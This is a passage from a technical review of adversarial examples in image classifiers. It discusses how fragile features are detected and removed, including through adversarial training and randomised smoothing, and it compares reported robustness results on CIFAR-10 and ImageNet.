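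Two networks may disagree for reasons unrelated to fragile features, so Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the images and tested the standard network again. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% with strong filtering on the images that only the standard network had classified correctly. With milder filtering, its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the images that only the robust network had classified correctly, and fell only from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both had classified correctly.

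Part of this contrast comes from how the images were sorted. Accuracy that starts at 0% can only rise, and accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall, whatever the change. The images that both networks classified correctly are a fairer comparison for the falling group, since they also started at 100%. For example, cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misleading group, but nearly as many new ones took their place, so the crop changed which images misled the network but hardly changed how many.

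Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of misleading images onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network then gave the original wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. When they took a misleading image apart and recombined its own pieces, the wrong answer returned 99.9% of the time, so the procedure had not destroyed the effect. In these photographs, at least, the fine detail misled the network only in combination with the broader structure of the same picture. A model that treats fragile features as faint signals added to an image, such as a sum of weak pixel values, leaves out this dependence.

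## How fragile features are detected

Training on altered images with wrong labels can show that a dataset contains useful fragile features. It does not show which features of a particular network are fragile, or whether a particular attack relied on one. To find out, researchers have attacked features one at a time, compared several networks, filtered images, and compared standard networks with robust ones.

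### Attacking one feature at a time

The definition of a fragile feature suggests a direct test. The tester picks one unit in the network's second-to-last layer, searches for the change to each image that pushes the unit's response furthest towards the wrong label, and checks whether the response still agrees with the label on average. A linear feature needs no search, because Goh's formula gives the worst change exactly. A unit in a deep network needs a search such as PGD, aimed at the unit itself because an attack on the whole classifier may not affect a fragile unit.

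Researchers seldom run this test. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) define each unit of that layer as a feature and adopt Ilyas and colleagues' definition of fragility, but they don't attack the units one by one. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) do attack features one by one, but their features are functions that each take an image and return a number, rather than units. They rely on a result that an extremely wide network trained in very small steps labels a new image by comparing it with every training image, using a fixed measure of similarity. The network's output is then a sum of these functions.

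Tsilivis and Kempe scored each function by how often its sign gave the right label, before and after a one-step attack. Some functions predicted the label accurately before the attack but hardly ever did after it. The robust functions tended to be those the network learns first in training. For separating cars from planes in CIFAR-10, the leading functions looked much the same across seven architectures.

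This is direct evidence of useful fragile features, but it comes from idealised networks. The features of ordinary networks change a good deal during training, so the fixed similarity measure describes them less well. The scoring is also lenient, because Tsilivis and Kempe call a feature robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero. A feature that is wrong on 80% of attacked images still counts as robust.

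Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, worked with ordinary networks. They define a unit's sensitivity by how far its response must move, with everything else fixed, to change the classifier's answer:

required change = (total for the correct label − total for the other label) / (unit's weight for the other label − its weight for the correct label)

Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 3. A unit whose weight is 0.5 higher for "dog" than for "cat" must rise by 6 to change the answer. If the difference in weights is 1.5, a rise of 2 is enough, so this unit is more sensitive. Suri and Evans worked out what the network would output after such a rise, then searched for an altered image that produced the same output. They did this for the most sensitive units of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5:

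| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Most sensitive unit | 33.0% |
| Any of the 4 most sensitive | 71.7% |
| Any of the 8 most sensitive | 93.1% |
| Any of the 16 most sensitive | 97.7% |
| Ordinary PGD | 97.8% |

These figures don't show that the chosen units are fragile. The search only has to reproduce the network's output, and other units can contribute to that. It even succeeded when aimed at units that barely respond to any image. Sensitivity also measures how much the answer depends on a unit, not how easily an attacker can change its activation. This may be why removing the most sensitive fifth of the units did not help. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3.

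### When a unit is not a feature

Even a perfect test of single units could miss fragile features, because a network can spread one feature over many units. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that a ResNet-18 sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 512 units. Its features have to share those units, which is called superposition, so activating one feature interferes slightly with others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that attacks on standard models activate many interfering features at once, and that the average interference is about twice as high as in robust models.

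An attack can therefore succeed without moving any one unit far. If 512 units each have a weight of 0.1 and the attacker shifts each response by 0.06 in the harmful direction, the total changes by about 3. That would cancel the cat's lead in the example above, even though each unit might look robust on its own.

One alternative is to test groups of units. *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (2022) sorts a layer's channels into a robust group and a fragile one. Each channel holds the responses of one filter. When the rest of the network received only the fragile group, it tended to give attacked images the attacker's label.

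Judging a unit by what it seems to detect is also risky. Researchers often name units after the visual concept that activates them most, and a unit that appears to detect wheels seems robust. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) describes an attack on this naming procedure. Altering fewer than 10% of the images used for naming, by at most 4/255, changed the concept assigned to more than 80% of the units in higher layers.

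### Entangled features

Springer and colleagues asked whether fragile features respond to artefacts unrelated to anything a person would recognise in the picture, or to small parts of recognisable things. For example, the texture of a dog's nose predicts "dog", but a faint change can disturb it. If a fragile feature responds to this texture, Springer and colleagues call it entangled with the robust feature that detects the whole dog.

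They tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained classifiers on altered images with wrong labels, using both the random and the fixed targets of Ilyas and colleagues.
2. They trained robust networks with various L2 budgets.
3. For each test image, they took another test image at random and altered it, with no limit on the size of the change, until a robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to the first. The rebuilt image should contain the robust features of the first image and nothing else related to its label.
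4. They tested the classifiers from step 1 on the rebuilt images.

If fragile features were unrelated artefacts, a classifier that had learned only fragile features should score about 10% on the rebuilt images, no better than guessing. The results were as follows:

| Classifier's training images | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | Rebuilt, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
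| Ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Altered, random targets | 46.8% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 21.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The scores with random targets could come from robust features that leaked into the training images, the problem that Goh identified. Leakage can't explain the scores with fixed targets, because the robust features there point to the wrong label. Springer and colleagues therefore treat those scores as a lower bound on the effect of entanglement.

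The bound is only 3 to 4 points above guessing, and it assumes that the robust networks used only robust features. No adversarially trained network resists every attack, so these networks probably kept some fragile features, which the rebuilding would have copied too. The experiment supports the idea that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, but it doesn't establish how many.

Entanglement would also change how to interpret pictures of fragile features. Mouton and colleagues say that these features generally look like noise when isolated. But the texture of a nose might also look like noise without its surroundings, so a pattern that looks meaningless may still be related to the object.

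### Comparing several networks

Crawford and colleagues test attacks instead of features. They train four copies of the attacked network, each from different random starting weights, and average the probabilities that the copies give to each label. If an attack on the original network also changes this average, it has probably altered a feature that all the copies learned from the data. If the average hardly changes, the attack has probably exploited a fault in the original network alone.

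To measure the change, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance between two lists of probabilities, p and q:

JS(p, q) = √(H(m) − (H(p) + H(q))/2)

Here m is the average of the two lists, and H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is larger when the probability is spread over more labels. The distance is 0 for identical lists. Its typical size depends on how confident the networks are, so Crawford and colleagues divide by a reference distance:

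JS_Δ = JS(P(x), P(x′)) / ρ

P(x) and P(x′) are the copies' average probabilities for the original and altered images. If the attack changed the label from "cat" to "dog", ρ is the average distance between an ordinary cat picture and an ordinary dog picture. A value near 0 means the alteration barely changed the copies' probabilities, and a value of 1 means it changed them by as much as the average difference between a cat picture and a dog picture.

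For example, suppose the copies typically give a cat picture a 95% probability of "cat" and a dog picture 5%. The attacked network now answers "dog", and the measure depends on what the copies make of the altered picture:

| Copies' probability of "cat" after the attack | JS_Δ |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 45% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 1.00 |

Crawford and colleagues counted the successful attacks below three cut-offs. The attacks were 100-step PGD on a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10:

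| Budget (L∞) | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These counts are the basis for the earlier estimate that weak attacks tend to exploit faults and stronger ones mostly alter features of the data. The trend is clear, and it also appeared on photographs of house numbers. But whether faults account for most of the weakest attacks depends on the cut-off, since their share at 1/255 ranges from 23% to 64%. All three cut-offs are strict about what counts as exploiting a fault. In the example, even if the copies were still 70% sure of "cat", the attack would count as having altered a feature of the data.

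The table also covers only successful attacks, and few succeeded at 1/255. The network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 66.5% at that budget and to 3.7% at 3/255. With the loosest cut-off, attacks that exploited faults therefore fooled the network on roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255, doubling in number even though their share of successful attacks fell.

The 0.2% at 8/255 describes only the adversarial examples that PGD returns, and PGD favours changes that other networks also respond to. The figure therefore doesn't show that faults are rare at that budget. For nearly every image, Nakkiran found adversarial examples within the same limit that fool only one network.

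Crawford and colleagues also used the copies to estimate how fragile the shared features are. They searched for the smallest change that altered these features enough to fool the attacked network. The average change was 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255) for a standard network and 0.051 (13/255) for an adversarially trained one.

The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features from the same data. If only one of the five networks learned a useful fragile feature, an attack on that feature would look like a fault. Conversely, a fault could look like a useful feature, because all five networks train on the same images and may memorise the same wrong labels, which would give them the same weaknesses.

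Testing with an ensemble of networks that share an architecture also can't separate what the data contain from what that architecture tends to learn. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon altered ImageNet photographs until the second-to-last layer of a standard ResNet-50 responded to each one as it did to a different, target photograph. They then compared other networks' responses to each altered photograph and its target. The average cosine similarity was 0.33 for a VGG16 and 0.28 for a later version of ResNet-50. When the changes came from a slightly robust ResNet-50, the figures rose to 0.53 and 0.50. Standard networks of different designs seem to share few features, so an ensemble of mixed architectures would be a stricter test of whether a feature comes from the data.

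Crawford and colleagues mention a simpler test that needs no extra networks. It checks whether an adversarial example keeps its target label after the random flips, crops and similar changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples usually keep the label, while Nakkiran's usually don't. The test works only if the attacked network was trained with such changes, and the result depends on how strong the changes are.

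### Filtering the image

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that repeat every two pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. With only fine detail left, the photographs looked almost blank without added contrast, yet a classifier labelled more than 50% of them correctly. With only the broadest waves left, they looked like simple blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes.

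The high-pass result shows that photographs contain a lot of information about the label that people can hardly see. It does not show that an ordinary classifier uses this information, because the classifiers in the experiment had nothing else to learn from. The experiment also did not test whether the features were fragile. Many probably were, because fine waves in photographs are usually faint, and Goh's formula heavily penalizes a feature that varies little.

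Yin and colleagues tested networks trained on ordinary images by adding one wave at a time to the test images and recording the error rate. A standard CIFAR-10 network made many errors with all but the broadest waves. Adversarially trained networks made far fewer errors with fine waves but slightly more with the broadest. The added waves had an L2 length of 4, eight times the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, and the researchers did not choose them to cause the most errors. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to a certain kind of noise. A network that makes few errors in it could still be vulnerable to a small, carefully chosen mixture of the same waves.

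### Comparing a standard network with a robust one

Comparing standard and robust networks, as *Natural Jammers* does, is also a way to look for fragile features that affect how unaltered photographs are classified. Zhang and colleagues call a photograph jammed if only the standard network mislabels it. For their main pair of ResNet-50s, 4.3% of ImageNet validation images were jammed. With 17 different robust networks, the share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

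Removing all waves that repeat every 4.5 pixels or less restored the correct label for 31.8% of the jammed images. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that fine detail had caused the network's errors.

But selection alone can produce a large recovery when a test uses only images the network got wrong, so that accuracy starts at 0%. Suppose that, for some images, any trivial change gives the network an even chance of classifying them correctly. Such a change will then correct half of these images in the test, whatever it does to the fine detail. If 64% of the jammed images were of this kind, a trivial change would restore 32% of the jammed images.

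The study's cropping test suggests that something like this happened. The 2% crop moved about a third of the images out of the jammed set. Not all of these were corrections, because some left when the robust network started to get them wrong. Still, the crop may have corrected nearly as many images as the filter did, although it was not designed to remove fine detail. Painting over the border, which leaves the detail elsewhere untouched, also restored some correct answers. The standard network's average confidence was 52% on the jammed images and 66% on those that only it labelled correctly, which also fits the idea that many of the jammed images were close calls.

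Selection could therefore explain most of the 31.8%. Filtering the 9,787 images that both networks mislabelled would be one check, since the standard network starts at 0% on those too. Choosing the images with a second standard network in place of the robust one would be another. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison.

Filtering would also be a poor remedy. It corrected the labels of about 680 jammed images but caused errors on about 4,900 images that both networks had labelled correctly.

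Which images are jammed depends heavily on the network. Typically, less than 15% of the images jammed for at least one of two different architectures were jammed for both. A harmful pattern in the photograph itself should affect different networks more consistently.

When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail, it produced the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. This does not prove that the detail is harmful only in its own picture, because a simple sum of signals could give the same result. Suppose the fine detail adds 0.5 to the score for "wolf", and the rest of a husky photograph leaves "wolf" 0.4 behind "husky". The detail changes the answer to "wolf". On a photograph of a truck, where "wolf" is 5 points behind, adding 0.5 does not change the answer. Zhang and colleagues paired the photographs at random, so most transplants would have been like the truck example. Moving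 the detail onto other huskies would be a better test.

### Fragile does not mean high-frequency

Researchers often describe fragile features as fine detail. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, for example, characterises them as having low amplitude and high frequency. Amplitude is what matters for an attack on pixel values. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the average brightness by 0.031 and the difference between neighbouring pixels by 0.063. This gives four cases, in which dogs have the opposite sign to cats:

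| Feature | Value for cats | Largest shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong stripes, one pixel wide | 0.20 | 0.063 | Robust |
| Faint stripes, one pixel wide | 0.02 | 0.063 | Fragile |
| Large difference in average brightness | 0.10 | 0.031 | Robust |
| Small difference in average brightness | 0.01 | 0.031 | Fragile |

Fine detail in photographs is usually faint, so high-frequency features are often fragile. Yin and colleagues found that attack patterns against a standard network contained a higher proportion of fine detail than photographs, but patterns against an adversarially trained network had about the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph. The mix also depends on how the attacker searches. Several proposed defences used JPEG compression to remove fine detail, but they failed because an attacker can search for harmful changes in the coarser detail.

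Measuring how much of each frequency a pattern contains also doesn't show how the waves line up. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with random noise that had the same frequencies as fog, but this lowered accuracy on images with the heaviest simulated fog from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### What a failed attack leaves open

One successful change to an image proves that an attacker can reverse the feature at that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on a feature's robust usefulness, as it does for robust accuracy.

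Suri and Evans's results contain an example. Besides testing ordinary networks, they trained one to depend less on any single unit, without adversarial training. They attacked it with an L∞ budget of 8/255, using PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, and compared it with an adversarially trained network:

| Network | PGD succeeds | An attack on one of 16 units succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 50.7% | 47.9% |
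| Trained to depend less on single units | 49.5% | 66.9% |

Suri and Evans's network is clearly the less robust of the two when each is judged by the more successful attack on it. They describe it as the more robust based on the PGD results, but the attacks on single units fooled it far more often than PGD did, so PGD missed an adversarial example for at least 17% of the images.

Proving that a feature is robust requires accounting for every input in the neighbourhood. This is possible for linear features and for one-pixel shifts. For pixel changes to a deep network's input, the proof requires a certified guarantee, which shows mathematically that no change within the budget can alter the answer.

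## How fragile features are removed

A network learns fragile features because they help it predict the labels of its training images. Researchers can change the images so that those features no longer help, or change the training so that relying on them increases the network's errors more than it reduces them. A network can also classify many noisy copies of an image and take the majority answer, which limits how much any small change to the image can affect the result.

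### A training set without fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 in which only robust features predict the label:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, say a photograph of a cat, they picked another training image at random, whatever it showed.
3. They altered the random image in 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to the cat.
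4. They stored the result with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary photographs.

The starting image must be unrelated to the cat photograph. If Ilyas and colleagues had started from the photograph itself, its fragile features would have stayed in the picture and still matched the label. If the starting image shows a truck, the fragile features of trucks may remain, but they don't help predict the label because the truck was chosen at random. The method assumes that the third step adds only the features the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues could not check this directly, since nobody has a list of all the other features.

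The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images:

| Training | No attack | L2 attack of 0.25 | L2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from other photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Adversarial, on photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

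Changing the images gave a network some robustness under a training method that normally gives it none. Attacks using up to 2,500 steps of PGD or a different loss function lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points, so the robustness was not due to a weak attack. When the images were rebuilt with a standard network instead of the robust one, accuracy under attack was only 0.82% at a budget of 0.25. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

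The method is of little use as a defence. It needs an adversarially trained network to start with, and at a budget of 0.5 the new network keeps less than half of that network's robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues used the images rebuilt from noise to trace part of the loss. At a budget of 0.25, the new network correctly classified 77.33% of the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% of rebuilt test images and 48.27% of ordinary test photographs. About half of the drop from 77.33% to 48.27% comes from testing on new images, and the other half from the difference between rebuilt images and real ones.

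### Why fragile features came back

In 2026, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with L∞ budgets:

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on photographs | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, on rebuilt images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, on photographs | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The rebuilt images still gave real protection at 3/255, but almost none at 8/255. This does not contradict the 2019 result, because changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance more than three times the budget of 0.5.

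The 61.6% for adversarial training is probably too high. Crawford and colleagues used an attack that has to produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. A ResNet-50 with similar accuracy on unaltered images scores 49.25% on RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack. Both figures are still far above 2.0%.

One possible explanation was that rebuilt images remove fragile features but leave the network with faults of its own, which adversarial training would have repaired. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their ensemble measure. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks left the other networks' answers almost unchanged, so most attacks had altered features that the networks shared. They also repeated the rebuilding procedure with the network trained on rebuilt images. The results looked like the random starting images, as they do when a standard network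 guides the procedure, so the new network had evidently gone back to using fragile features.

Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that a dataset does not determine how a network measures what is in it. In the example of pixel rows that brighten by 0.01 per pixel in cat pictures, averaging all 31 differences between neighbouring pixels gives a robust feature, and averaging every second difference gives a fragile one. Both averages are exactly 0.01 on an unaltered row, so a network can fit a training set of such rows perfectly with the fragile measurement, even though the set contains only the robust gradient. The two averages differ only on altered rows, which standard training never includes.

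### Adversarial training

Adversarial training supplies those altered images. It chooses the weights θ that minimise the average error under the worst change to each image:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The effect on a fragile feature follows from the simplest training objective, in which a feature f with positive weight w adds −w·y·f(x) to the error. The attacker raises this error by making y·f(x + δ) as low as possible. Averaged over the data, the result is

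−w × (robust usefulness of f)

Standard training uses a feature's ordinary correlation with the label, so weight on any useful feature lowers the error. Adversarial training uses robust usefulness instead, which is negative for a fragile feature, so any weight on that feature raises the error. The faint edge between two pixels, for example, had a correlation of 1 with the label and a robust usefulness of about −2.1. Each unit of weight on it lowers the ordinary error by 1 and raises the adversarial error by about 2.1. Weight on the strong edge, which has a robust usefulness of 0.69, lowers both errors. If several features depend on different pixels, an attacker with an L∞ budget can attack them all fully at once, and their contributions add up.

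Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training because, with seven steps of PGD per image, each update of the network requires about eight gradient calculations instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this repeated search as the reason the method is hard to apply to large networks and datasets. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut computing time by 8–25% by training on unaltered images first and switching to adversarial training later, with robustness as good or better.

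A related method, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the network against small changes to its weights instead of to the image. Crawford and colleagues found that it removes faults but not fragile features. Under attack at 1/255, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. The share of successful attacks that exploited faults, by their loosest cut-off, fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But at 5/255, accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. The average change needed to alter the shared features also stayed the same, whereas adversarial training roughly quadruples it.

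### What the Gaussian model predicts

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of adversarial training exactly for their model of two bell-shaped classes. By their Theorem 2, adversarial training with an L2 budget learns the same centres as standard training but inflates the variances by which the classifier divides them. In a direction where the true variance is v, the learned variance is

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

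Without an attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives v. For small budgets, 1/λ grows roughly as the square root of the budget.

The extra term hardly matters where v is large, but it swamps a small v. For the earlier two-dimensional example, with centres at ±1 and ±0.1, the formula gives:

| 1/λ | Learned variances | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy after an L2 attack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
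| 0 | 1.00 and 0.0025 | 1 to 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.02 and 0.016 | 1 to 6.2 | 93.9% | 63.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.19 and 0.117 | 1 to 1.0 | 86.4% | 79.3% |

The classifier behaves as if the narrow direction were much noisier than it is, but it never drops that direction altogether. The second weight stays above a tenth of the first however large 1/λ becomes, and one tenth is the ratio between the positions of the centres.

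The numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem holds for small enough budgets and for a slightly simplified attacker that converges to the real one as the number of dimensions grows.

Ilyas and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case over possible centres, adversarial training brings the direction of the most damaging change closer to the line between the two centres. For the standard classifier in the table, the angle between them is 83 degrees, so an attacked image hardly moves towards the other class. In the last row, the angle is 40 degrees. They offer this better alignment as the reason why gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people than those of standard ones.

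### Fewer features in the same space

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reported that adversarial training reduces superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units, but did not explain why. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that the robust network has fewer features to store because it has dropped the fragile ones.

The experiment used a small network that compresses 100 input numbers into 20 units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Each input number counts as one feature and is zero most of the time. Thirty "robust" features were multiplied by 6, and the other 70 by 0.2. In every version of the experiment, the adversarially trained network dropped those 70 and no others. A standard network kept all 100 features in the two versions where the inputs were most often zero, so lack of space was not the reason for dropping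 them.

The match is less surprising than it sounds, because of the size of the attack. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, the budget is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a faint feature can have. An attack of that size can overwhelm any faint feature, while leaving the feature out causes an error of at most 0.04. The experiment also has no labels, so "fragile" here means only "faint". It shows that giving up faint features is enough to reduce superposition, but whether this happens in image classifiers is untested.

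### Retraining only the batch normalisation

Walter and colleagues asked how much robustness a standard network can gain while keeping the filters it has learned. They used batch normalisation, a step that follows each filter in many networks. It subtracts the filter's average response, divides by the spread of its responses, then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. A multiplier near zero switches the filter off. In their ResNet-20, these learned numbers make up 0.15% of the parameters.

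They trained the network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, froze everything else, and continued with adversarial training on the batch normalisation alone. AutoAttack then tested the results at 8/255 on 1,000 images:

| What adversarial training changed | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard network) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Averages and spreads only | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| Learned numbers only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
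| Both | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Both, plus the first and last layers | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| The whole network, from the start | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Rescaling existing filters recovered about 70% of the robust accuracy that full adversarial training achieved, but ordinary accuracy fell sharply. The method only worked with learned filters. When Walter and colleagues adversarially trained the batch normalisation of a network with random filters, the network's accuracy was 56.7% without an attack and only 2.0% with one.

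They suspect that the retraining works by switching off some fragile features, since the multipliers fell on average. Rescaling can also cancel the fragile part of Goh's mixtures, in which a robust feature r is combined with a fragile, useless one n. Suppose two fragile filters measure 0.8r + 0.6n and 0.8r − 0.6n. If the next layer adds the first to half of the second, some of n remains, but doubling the second filter's response cancels n completely and leaves 1.6r. So a network can contain robust features even if none of its filters is robust, and retraining 0.15% of its parameters may be enough to isolate some of them. The remaining gap of 12 points suggests that others have to be learned from scratch.

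### Averaging over noise

None of these methods comes with a proof that an attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does. It makes many copies of an image, adds separate bell-shaped random noise to each, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the network would give the label "cat" to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the image with an L2 length below

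σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell-shaped curve has a share p of its area to the left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33, and the certified radius is 1.16.

The formula is derived from the worst case, in which an attacker turns the vote with the smallest possible change to the image. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The share labelled "cat" falls fastest if the boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. For a flat boundary with a share p on the cat side, the distance from the centre of the cloud to the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), and the majority changes only when the centre crosses it. For a boundary of any other shape with the same p, the attacker needs a change at least as large. The proof holds for any network, even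 one that is fragile everywhere.

| Share of copies labelled "cat" | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

In practice, p must be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical and requires a lot of computation. If the network classifies all 1,000 copies in a sample as "cat", then p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. If it classifies all 100,000 copies in a larger sample as "cat", the radius grows only to 2.01, while the computation for that single image increases a hundredfold.

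The network also has to handle the noise, which at σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, and learning to do so removes fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues expect added noise to harm fragile features more than robust ones, and this happens in their two-cloud model. Noise with σ = 0.5 lowers the accuracy of the wide direction on its own from 84.1% to 81.4%, and that of the narrow, fragile direction from 97.7% to 57.9%. A classifier trained on the noisy data weights the wide and narrow directions 1 to 0.5, compared with 1 to 40 without noise. This change comes from the training. Taking a majority over noisy copies would not change any of the answers of a classifier with a flat boundary, since the noise is equally likely to push an input either way.

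An L2 guarantee covers little of an L∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 covers all changes of up to about 5/255 per value, short of the usual 8/255. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 49 times as many values, the same radius covers less than one step out of 255. Other methods can prove robustness for L∞ budgets directly, but they greatly reduce accuracy. One 2020 network on RobustBench is provably robust at 8/255 on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images, but it classifies only 44.73% of all test images correctly without an attack.

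Filtering an image before classifying it takes far less computation, but such defences have often failed against attackers who know about the filter and search for changes it doesn't remove.

### Robust accuracy and its price

The highest robust accuracies all come from adversarial training, with more images and larger networks than in the early experiments. These are CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench at 8/255. The two numbers in each network's name give its depth and width, and the synthetic images come from image generators:

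| Network | Synthetic training images | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

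CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the last network had 6,000 synthetic images for every real one. Ilyas and colleagues' account would explain why robust training needs so many, since a network that is kept from using fragile features gets less information from each image. But the returns are shrinking, as the last step in the table took six times as many images and a larger network to gain 3 points.

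*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18, a small network, reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training that used little compute. Training collapsed in about half of all runs with the basic recipe, but an added safeguard prevented this in all four runs that tested it. The only method in the comparison with higher accuracy needs several times as much compute.

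*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step added after adversarial training that suppresses small variations of each feature around its average. These variations contribute little to accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. Adding the step to the best CIFAR-10 network in the table raised its score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, the step also hides the gradient that AutoAttack follows, and an attack that works around this lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network, whose score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% and then fell to 68.94%. It also happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without the step.

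This matters for ImageNet because a network with the same addition ranks first there. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its accuracy as 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 78.80% without an attack. If an adapted attack lowered the accuracy under attack by as much as it did for the CIFAR networks, about 59% or 60% would remain. Bunzel also notes that the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so better unlisted results may exist.

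Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with standard networks of the same architecture, where published figures allowed it. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, both at a budget of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. With the smaller L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 4.0 points.

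## Whether fragile features can be avoided

Adversarial training makes classifiers far less fragile but somewhat less accurate, and attacks still fool the best of them on many images. Turnbull and Čevora argue that instability is unavoidable because it follows from the task of sorting images into categories. They give four reasons: every classifier has a boundary, the symmetries of images put more points near it, labels and photographs leave out much of the scene, and classifying images better than people do takes ever more fragile features. Each has some truth, but none shows that a classifier must fail on ordinary photographs after a change too faint to see.

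### Every classifier has a boundary

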